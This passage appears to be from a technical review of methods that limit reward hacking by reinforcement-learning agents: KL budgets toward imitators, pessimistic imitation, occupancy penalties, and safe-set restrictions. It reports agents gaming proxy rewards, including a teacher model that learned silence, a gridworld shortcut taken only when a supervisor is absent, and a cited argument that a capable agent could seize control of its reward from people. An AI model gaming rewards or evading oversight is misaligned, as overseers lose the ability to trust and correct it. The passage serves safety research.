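The total KL divergence is 6.91 nats, or ln 1,000, and later steps add almost nothing. If the imitator had kept giving X a 1% chance, the total over 1,000 steps would have been 4,605 nats. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which adds no divergence and leaves its whole KL budget available.

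A limit below the number of nats the plan requires would prevent the agent from following the plan with certainty, so the theorem doesn't imply that every limit fails. However, a 10-nat limit would still allow a 69-nat plan in about 15% of lifetimes. The theorem doesn't establish whether the plan is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on the separate argument that a capable agent could get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward from people.

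More training data doesn't solve the problem. It can only make new events harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof uses only the step count. "Step one billion" takes very few bits to describe, yet it is unprecedented when it arrives. The same is true of "step one trillion", which comes after a thousand times as much data. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

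Limiting total variation would be worse, because the agent would then make only optimal actions more likely than the reference does, even if the reference copied the people perfectly. If the agent made a less rewarding course of action more likely, it could earn more reward at the same total variation by moving some of that extra probability to an optimal course.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

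Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the reference policy for the teacher. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

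The trained agents mostly learned to say nothing, although a teacher could also earn this reward by being kind or interesting. An empty line from the teacher tended to bring an empty line from the student, which the rating model scored as neutral (0.5). The agents allowed 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into an episode. The 10-nat limit was too tight for agents to change the spacing, and those agents produced silence less reliably.

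The agents used much of their divergence budget on the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence, as in the table above. The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower average might be expected to make the teacher more like Mixtral's usual teacher. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence, not divergence per token.

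GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, and it rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. It also rated the original teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs.

The researchers doubt that people would behave like these agents. Ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from the people behind the training data than from the model of those people. Their estimate is informal because nobody counted such conversations.

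In the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, images that look unchanged but have been altered just enough that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer searches a small neighborhood for the point where a learned model is most wrong. The commenter suggests also checking whether a high-level summary of the text looks normal, but isn't sure a summary of the bad behavior would get a low probability, and says someone would need to test this.

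The experiment supports only some steps of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the results don't confirm that the best-rewarded policies are generally simple to describe. The agent's own first empty lines, rather than an unprecedented outside event, created the unusual situation. Cohen and colleagues consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full failure. The evidence also comes from only one conversational setup and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

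Mixtral is also several generations old. More capable models might learn more accurately which behavior is implausible, which would raise the penalty for silence. Or they might be better at continuing any pattern that an agent starts, which would lower it. Meng and colleagues found in a newer model that a few dozen token choices can redirect a whole answer, but they studied mathematics, not harmful behavior.

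### Using the lowest plausible probability

The probabilities in a narrow bell curve or a wide mixture must add up to 1, so a model that can't predict what a person would do still has to assign all of its probability to actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes this requirement. Its pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands control to the demonstrator.

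Suppose two models of the shopper fit her April-to-September diary equally well. On an icy January morning, one model predicts that she keeps her usual habits, and the other predicts that she avoids the ice.

| | Walk | Bus | Stay at home | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual habits | 30% | 60% | 10% | |
| Avoids the ice | 5% | 65% | 30% | |
| Average of the two | 17.5% | 62.5% | 20% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 5% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

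On a July morning the two models agree, so the pessimistic imitator never asks for help. In January, an agent that always walks diverges from the models' average by ln(1/0.175), or 1.7 nats, so a limit of 2 nats would allow that agent. If the shopper in fact avoids the ice, the agent's divergence from her is 3.0 nats, and the limit has allowed an agent it was meant to exclude. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is also 3.0 nats, so a 2-nat limit on that divergence would exclude the agent.

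This works whenever the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, because the pessimistic imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's probability ratios against the imitator are therefore at least as large as those against the demonstrator, and so is the divergence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. They summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives zero probability to any action that the demonstrator never takes, even after an unprecedented event.

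The agent must be able to decline to act, because the pessimistic imitator sometimes gives no action enough probability. The designer can have a person take over in those cases, and can treat an interrupted run as worth nothing to encourage the agent to act whenever the limit allows.

A model belongs to the set of plausible models if its current weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models at least as likely, itself included. If the true demonstrator's prior weight is $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ makes this probability at least 99%, but the designer has to estimate $w$ without knowing which model is true. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but leads to more questions.

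### How often it asks

The pessimistic imitator would be useless if it asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper proves a bound on the probability $\theta_t$ of asking at step $t$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Since the sum of the cubes is finite, questions must become rarer, but they don't have to stop. An imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy such a bound and ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

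The constants are very large. With two actions, half the initial weight on the true demonstrator, and $\alpha = 0.005$, the right-hand side is 960 million. The imitator could therefore ask with a probability of 10% or more at up to nearly a trillion steps.

A small simulation did much better than that. In it, a travel agency employee chose restaurant features for three demanding clients, and the imitator considered about half a million models of her habits. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The proven bound for this simulation exceeds $10^{44}$, so the theory gives little indication of how often such an imitator would ask in practice. But the simulation was favorable to the imitator, because the candidate models included the true model of the employee's habits.

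The 2021 paper also proves that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely when the imitator acts by itself. With the same two actions and the same $\alpha$, the bound over 100 steps is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in $10^{9{,}000}$. The guarantee is therefore weak for harm that is merely rare and useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

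### Why nobody can build it yet

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of candidate models. A real person is unlikely to match any computer model exactly, and the 2021 paper leaves the case of an approximate match to later research. The method also requires computing the weight of every candidate, which is feasible for half a million simple models of restaurant preferences, but nobody knows how to do it for all the ways a person might write or act.

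Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of trained models might be a step toward an approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues found that the networks in their ensembles became confident together in some unfamiliar regions. If all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, the lowest probability any of them assigns can still be too high, and then the imitator won't ask for help.

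A faithful version would have another drawback. In the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter writes that the plan seems to work until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another commenter argues that people can judge a wider range of results than of methods. For example, someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it made no sense as things that person might do. Cohen and colleagues say that the approach could limit superhuman performance, and claim only that it points to an agent that avoids catastrophe and is "decently" superhuman.

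### Pessimism about reward

Designers can also apply pessimism to the reward instead of the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests this in the kind of training used for chatbots. With an ordinary learned reward, a KL penalty toward the reference made the trained model much better. With a reward model adjusted to be pessimistic, the model trained without the penalty did better than the one trained with it, even though it diverged much further from the reference. In that setting, then, the penalty mostly compensated for errors in the reward, and divergence wasn't harmful in itself. The comparison measured how often judges preferred the answers, not whether the method would prevent rare, serious harm.

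*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the open-mindedness that causes trouble in the imitator as a safeguard. The agent maximizes reward and has one or more trusted mentors, who can be people or other policies. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for rewards as low as some large negative number $-L$. In familiar circumstances, long experience makes such a loss seem very unlikely. After a simple event that has never happened before, the agent can't rule out that everything will now go badly. If it gives this outcome a probability of one in a million and $L$ is two million, its expected reward falls to about −1, which is low enough for a mentor to take control.

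Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own optimizing never causes a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor at nearly all times, while handing over control less and less often. Like the pessimistic imitator, it can't yet run on a real computer, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over later could be unable to stop the successor.

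The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers must still study how realistic this assumption is, since a mentor takes over after other policies have acted. For example, a careful driver who takes the wheel from the agent starts at whatever speed and on whatever road the agent has chosen.

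## Limiting the states visited instead of the actions taken

A designer could also try to keep the agent out of unfamiliar states. Laidlaw and colleagues, who ran the traffic experiment described at the start, propose penalizing an agent for spending its time in different states than the reference policy does, even if it acts in those states exactly as the reference would.

### A car beside a cliff

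Laidlaw and colleagues motivate the idea in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, with the example of a car driving along a coastal highway beside a steep cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The proxy reward favors arriving quickly, but not necessarily staying on the road. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn toward the cliff hardly changes the car's action probabilities but leads to disaster. A penalty on changes in action probabilities strong enough to prevent this would also stop the car from improving on the reference policy.

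Suppose the reference drives off a cliff once in a million steps and the agent once in a thousand, and neither can get back to the road. Over 1,000 steps, the agent spends on average 37% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, compared with 0.05% for the reference. The divergences are as follows:

| Measure | Action probabilities, average per step | Share of time on and off the road |
|---|---|---|
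| KL (nats) | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.63 | 270 |

The occupancy measure registers the crash at every step that follows it, while the action probabilities differ only until the car leaves the road. For KL divergence, an exact identity relates the two penalties:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\mu_\rho(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_\pi(s)\,\|\,\mu_\rho(s)\big)+\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

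The sum on the right is the ordinary penalty on actions, averaged over the agent's states. The term before it penalizes the agent for being in unusual states. At the fork, this term would penalize all the agent's time on the side road, not only the turn. A designer can also use the state term alone, which lets the agent reach ordinary states by unusual actions.

The first version measured the difference in occupancy as the sum of its absolute values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward can't change by more than this sum, whatever the reward function is. An agent whose sum is limited to 0.1 can therefore lose at most 0.1 of true reward compared with the reference. This guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy, so it applies equally to a policy that improves the proxy for good reasons and one that exploits it. The later version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR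 in 2025, adds an assumption about the proxy.

### Correlated proxies and Theorem 5.1

Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. $J(\pi,R)$ is policy $\pi$'s expected true reward, averaged over its occupancy measure, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference's state-action pairs. $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the same quantities for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy $r$-correlated if

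$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\rho}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\rho,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\rho,R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the proxy and true rewards, computed only over the states and actions the reference policy reaches, so the proxy may be very wrong elsewhere. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

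Theorem 5.1 applies to any agent that avoids state-action pairs the reference never visits:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\rho,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\rho,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\rho)}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the agent's gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The right-hand side subtracts a penalty from the gain in proxy reward, and the penalty grows as the agent's occupancy diverges from the reference's. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4 and the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall.

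The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Call the results $Z$ for the true reward and $\tilde Z$ for the proxy. The difference $E=\tilde Z-rZ$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference, $E$ averages zero and its variance is $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. Under the agent, its average is

$$\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_\rho)\,E=\sum_{s,a}\big(\sqrt{\mu_\rho}\,E\big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_\rho}{\sqrt{\mu_\rho}}\right)\ \le\ \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\rho)}.$$

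The last step applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the square root of the product of the two factors' sums of squares. Here those sums are the variance of $E$ and the chi-squared divergence. The agent's average of $\tilde Z$ therefore exceeds $r$ times its average of $Z$ by at most the square root of the variance times the divergence, and rearranging gives the theorem. In the worst case, the agent seeks out the state-action pairs where the proxy is most inflated, and the divergence limits how far it can concentrate on them.

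The theorem suggests maximizing $J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\rho)}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Copying the reference makes the bound zero, so an agent that maximizes this objective can't do worse than the reference in true reward, though it may not do better. By the same inequality, no agent can raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so a positive bound requires a proxy gain of more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that limit. This fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8 and 95% for 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, where some policy improves both rewards but the bound can't rise above zero. They also construct examples where maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy.

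The designer has to know the correlation $r$ to set the penalty, and rare disasters make it hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, and the true reward equals the proxy except during a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million units and occurs in one-billionth of the reference policy's steps. If the disaster is unrelated to the proxy, it raises the true reward's standard deviation to about 32 and lowers the correlation to about 0.03. A sample of a million steps has a 0.1% chance of including the disaster. If the sample misses it, the measured correlation is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

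### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Theorem A.5 in the same paper covers nearly every penalty on action probabilities. The penalty can use any measure in a broad family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation, averaged over the agent's discounted states and then scaled by any strictly increasing function that starts at zero. For each such penalty and each $r$ between 0 and 1, the theorem gives an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the reference on the penalized proxy but worse on the true reward.

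The construction has four states. In two of them the proxy and the true reward agree, and the agent can't change how long it spends there. The other two are a "good" state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and a "bad" state, where these values are reversed. The agent decides only how soon to move from the good state to the bad one, and it can't return.

With a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.999, the good and bad states together take up a quarter of the discounted time. The reference leaves the good state with probability 0.001 at each step, which splits that time evenly between the two. An agent that leaves with probability 0.002 spends twice as long in the bad state as in the good one. Its expected proxy reward rises by about 0.083 and its true reward falls by the same amount, while its average action divergence is only 0.00003 nats per step. A KL penalty would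 need a coefficient above about 2,600 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the required coefficient is ten times larger, so no fixed coefficient is enough for every horizon.

The change produces a chi-squared divergence of 0.028 between the occupancy measures. The resulting penalty under Theorem 5.1 is 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083.

The theorem doesn't imply that action penalties fail in every environment, and it concerns the average divergence per step. If we add up the discounted divergence in this example instead of averaging it, the total is about 0.03 nats and doesn't vanish as the horizon grows. The construction therefore doesn't show that limits on the total divergence over a run fail.

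### Estimating how unusual a state is

An action penalty is easy to compute, because both policies can report their action probabilities. Neither policy can report how often it visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates this with a discriminator, a neural network that tries to tell the agent's experience from the reference's. Each round of training has five steps:

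1. Run the agent and the reference for the same number of trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to judge which policy produced each state-action pair. With perfect training, its output $\hat d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_\rho(s,a)$.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence $\widehat{\chi^2}$ by averaging $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the agent's pairs.
4. Subtract a charge from the proxy reward for each pair. The charge is the pair's estimated ratio, $e^{\hat d(s,a)}$, multiplied by $\lambda$ and divided by the square root of the divergence from step 3.
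5. Update the agent on the new rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the agent visits a pair 100 times as often as the reference does, the subtracted term is proportional to 100. In the KL version of the algorithm, it is proportional to ln 100, about 4.6.

The exponential can produce enormous numbers, and without a cap, numerical errors prevented training from finishing. The researchers therefore capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward. They also discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, which suggests that average performance isn't very sensitive to its size. Beyond the cap, however, the penalty stops growing as the agent moves further from the reference. A designer who used the trimmed estimate to check Theorem 5.1's bound could also miss rare visits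 to very unusual states.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other settings, each with its own reference and a flawed proxy.

- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The reference imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used during COVID-19.
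- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The reference imitates a standard controller.
- In the language-model setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a grid of squares that the agent moves through, a robot waters tomatoes. It can also stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

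The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, for the best penalty coefficient tested. Higher is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
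| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-only KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| State-only chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

The glucose results are the strongest evidence for limiting states. Neither action penalty produced a policy that beat the reference at any coefficient, but the state-action chi-squared penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that stays close to the reference's actions but tends to give slightly less insulin. The small differences accumulate in the patient's body until glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

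In the pandemic simulator, every occupancy penalty beat the reference, but the best of them achieved only about a fifth of the available improvement.

State-only chi-squared did poorly in traffic. Its median of −2,180 was barely better than the reference's −2,280 and well below what the simpler action penalties achieved. The next weaker coefficient tested gave −42,240, so a single step took the penalty from letting the agent exploit the proxy to suppressing nearly all improvement. State-only KL had a good median in traffic, but its standard deviation across runs was 22,600, about ten times the reference's score. Penalizing states and actions together was more dependable there.

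The coefficient also matters in the glucose simulator, where a state-action chi-squared coefficient of 0.01 was the best and 0.05 gave −113,300, worse than the reference. In theory, a penalty that's too strong should only make the agent copy the reference, but in practice it can also do harm. The best state-action chi-squared coefficient was one-fifth of the proxy's standard deviation in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, but only one-fiftieth in the pandemic simulator. Designers can use these ratios as a rough starting point.

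When no safe reference is available, the first version of the paper suggests rewarding the agent for visiting different states from a policy already known to exploit the proxy. This also worked in its experiments. But the method requires a known exploit, and the agent may still find a different one.

### Single replies and long tasks

The table has no occupancy results for the language model because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. A chatbot that gives a single reply doesn't influence which prompt it receives. If we treat the whole reply as one action, the agent and the reference face identical states, so the state term in the identity above is zero. The two penalties are also the same for chi-squared and the other measures in Theorem A.5's family.

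The experiment therefore compared only KL with chi-squared. Chi-squared did slightly better and varied less between runs. When another language model judged the replies against the reference policy's, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The worst of the five KL runs won 11.9% of comparisons, compared with 52.0% for the worst chi-squared run.

We can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens produces a given text, so the text's probability already reflects every earlier choice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL penalties on actions and on occupancy are then equal up to a constant factor, which the penalty coefficient can absorb.

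They expect the two KL penalties to differ when developers optimize language-model agents over multi-turn conversations or with tools. Whether the penalties differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the complete transcript, including every reply from a user or tool, each state still has only one history, and the probabilities of those replies cancel from the ratio between the policies, as they did in the sum rule. The two penalties therefore still agree.

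Limiting states differs from limiting actions if the state describes the world instead, for example which files exist or how much money is in an account. Many sequences of commands can produce the same files. An agent that deletes all the backups through a series of ordinary-looking commands would be penalized at every later step without backups. An agent that writes a normal report in an unusual order would be penalized less than under an action penalty, or not at all if the penalty depends only on the state. The designer has to choose what the state describes, and anything left out of that description doesn't affect the penalty.

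### States that the reference's record leaves out

The discriminator learns what is normal from samples of the reference's behavior, so it has the least information about states the reference rarely visits, which matter most here. In the experiments outside language modeling, a training batch held between 3,000 and 100,000 steps. A state that takes up one-millionth of the reference's time would usually be missing even from the largest batch. The discriminator would then have only the agent's visits to that state to learn from, and couldn't distinguish it from one that the reference enters once in a billion steps, even though the true ratios differ by a factor of 1,000. The advantage of chi-squared over KL for rare harms depends on estimating such large ratios accurately.

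Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator in the glucose simulator, where they could compare its output with the exact log-ratio, and found that it was a good approximation. But glucose is a single number, and estimation is likely to be harder in a world described by thousands of variables.

Even with perfect estimates, the penalty doesn't distinguish good unfamiliar states from bad ones. Theorem 5.1 excludes every state-action pair that the reference never visits, which includes the robot's slow but successful way of stacking blocks. The agent can visit states that are rare under the reference, but the penalty is large. An agent that spends half its time in a state where the reference spends one-millionth of its time has a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. With a correlation of 0.8, it would have to raise the proxy by more than 300 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed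 any improvement. The method is therefore most useful when the reference already does good things fairly often and the agent only has to do them more.

### When no penalty weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a good policy above both the reference policy and a policy that exploits the reward. In four gridworlds, they trained the good policy on the true reward and the exploiting policy on the flawed observed reward. The reference was a safe policy frozen after its initial training.

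Sometimes no penalty weight makes the good policy score highest. Suppose the observed reward is 10 for the reference, 12 for the good policy and 20 for the exploit, and their divergences from the reference are 0, 1 and 3. The good policy scores higher than the reference only if the weight is below 2, and higher than the exploit only if the weight is above (20 − 12)/(3 − 1) = 4, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

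The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers computed the action probabilities in two ways. One made an action's probability rise smoothly with its estimated value, and the other took the action with the highest estimated value but explored at random 5% of the time.

| Action probabilities | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
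|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Smooth | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | Root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No penalty weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds. The agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points when it is really worth −1. The observed reward for this exploit is so high that a penalty strong enough to prevent it also rules out the good policy. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut that lowers its observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A suitable weight always existed in this environment with smooth probabilities.

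These results don't contradict Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the agent won't do worse than the reference. The test compared three fixed policies, so it didn't show whether training with a penalty would find a fourth that improves modestly on the reference. The quality of the reference probably matters too. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, the reference had learned from the true reward and then took 10% of its actions at random, so it was already close to a good policy. Opryshko and colleagues' references still had much room for improvement.

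Opryshko and colleagues' method filters the agent's experience instead of tying the agent to a reference policy. Each time the agent observes a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. They report performance comparable to training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

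The method needs initial data without any exploits, which in the gridworlds came from versions of the environment with the exploit removed. In the tomato task, it also needed a model of the world that would stay accurate despite the misleading observations. If the agent's current estimate already assigns high value to the wrong thing, the filter will let the exploit through.

### Restricting the agent to a certified safe set

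An occupancy penalty discourages the agent from visiting dangerous states. Some 2026 designs aim to exclude those states entirely by specifying a safe set in advance and preventing the agent from leaving it.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts from a "behavior policy" that explores at random but only within the safe set. The agent learns from that policy's experience and reweights its actions toward higher reward. If the behavior policy can never leave the safe set, the agent can't either, however strongly it reweights, because it only takes actions that the behavior policy might take. The agent can still visit safe states in very different proportions from the behavior policy, which a strict occupancy penalty would prevent.

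The argument holds only if the behavior policy has exactly zero probability of leaving the safe set. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "primarily conceptual", since it may be trivial to satisfy in some environments and difficult in others. They build the behavior policy either from a hand-designed controller or by training a network on safe data. They acknowledge that the network version isn't strictly guaranteed to be safe when it runs, because the network may give some probability to going outside the data. Learned policies often do this, as the Minecraft example showed. Lim and colleagues therefore use the network version only to learn from existing data, without exploration.

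*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the parameters of the agent's neural network. The designer labels each state-action pair that can lead directly to an unsafe state. The method lists every state where such an action exists and computes a range for each parameter so that any network within those ranges prefers a safe action in all the listed states. When the agent later learns a new task, the method moves its parameters back into range after every update.

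This guarantee covers the listed dangerous states whether or not any policy has reached them, so it directly addresses the gap in the per-step safety argument. But it requires a finite or discretized set of states, and the agent must always take its most probable action. It also certifies safety only for the original task, so a new task with different dangers needs new labels. The computed ranges can be overly cautious, especially for deeper networks, which leaves the agent less room to learn. Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of gridworld, where it kept the agent safe on the original task, while a penalty on changes to important parameters did not reliably do so.

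They also describe how some older methods obtain guarantees. Shielding replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs, which typically requires an abstract model of the environment. SPoRt caps the ratio between the agent's and a base policy's probability for each action. Its bound on the chance of a safety violation grows with the length of the episode until it no longer guarantees anything. A quantilizer's ratio grows for the same reason when it chooses each action separately.

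| Method | What it restricts | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Share of time in each state | Reference samples and a correlated proxy |
| Modification-considering value learning | Experience the agent learns from | Initial data free of exploits |
| Safe-support Q-learning | Actions available to the agent | A behavior policy that never leaves the safe set |
| SafeAdapt | Network parameters | Labels for all immediately dangerous actions |
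| Shielding | Actions while the agent runs | An abstract model of the environment |

SafeAdapt's labels account for only the next step. A car traveling at 90 km/h toward a wall 20 meters away hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The designer must mark that state as unsafe too, and then mark the actions that lead to it, which requires knowing how quickly the car can stop.

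## Recovery from deviations and correction of the reference

Occupancy penalties and safe sets are meant to keep an agent out of unfamiliar states, but such a state does little harm if the reference policy could continue from it almost as well as usual. For example, a driver who misses her exit may end up on a road she has never seen and still arrive only ten minutes late.

### What one departure costs

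Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that makes this precise. They stated it for discounted rewards. For costs over a run of $T$ steps, it becomes

$$J(\pi)-J(\rho)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s_t)-\rho(a\mid s_t)\big)\,C_t(s_t,a)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total cost, and $C_t(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ if the reference makes every later choice. The agent's extra cost is therefore a sum, over the states it visits, of how much worse its action is than the reference's if the reference then takes over.

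To see why, let the agent make the first $t$ choices of a run and the reference make the rest. With $t=0$ this hybrid is the reference, and with $t=T$ it is the agent. Raising $t$ by one passes a single choice from the reference to the agent, in a state the agent has reached, and the resulting change in cost is one term of the sum. All $T$ changes add up to the difference in cost between the agent and the reference.

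At the fork, where the agent always takes the side road and the reference takes it 1% of the time, only one term of the identity is nonzero. It equals 0.99 times the difference between the reference's costs on the two roads. The identity therefore depends on how the reference performs on the side road, which tests can't reveal if they include no runs there.

Kakade and Langford call a related problem a "measure mismatch". The effect of a small policy change depends on how good the new actions are in the states the old policy visits, but the effect of a large change depends on how good they are in the states the new policy visits. Their algorithm therefore mixes only a small share of the new policy into the old one. Suppose the effective horizon is 400 steps and a single new action typically raises the discounted average reward by 10% of its maximum, a very large gain. The update that guarantees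 an improvement would still use the new policy's action only once in 16,000 steps.

Kakade and Langford also recommend starting runs in many different states. In one example, a policy moves at random along a line of 50 states and is twice as likely to step back as forward. It needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the far end, but a run can begin there. A designer could test a reference in the same way, by starting it on the side road. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that being able to choose the starting state is a much stronger assumption than having only experience without resets.

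### Recoverability

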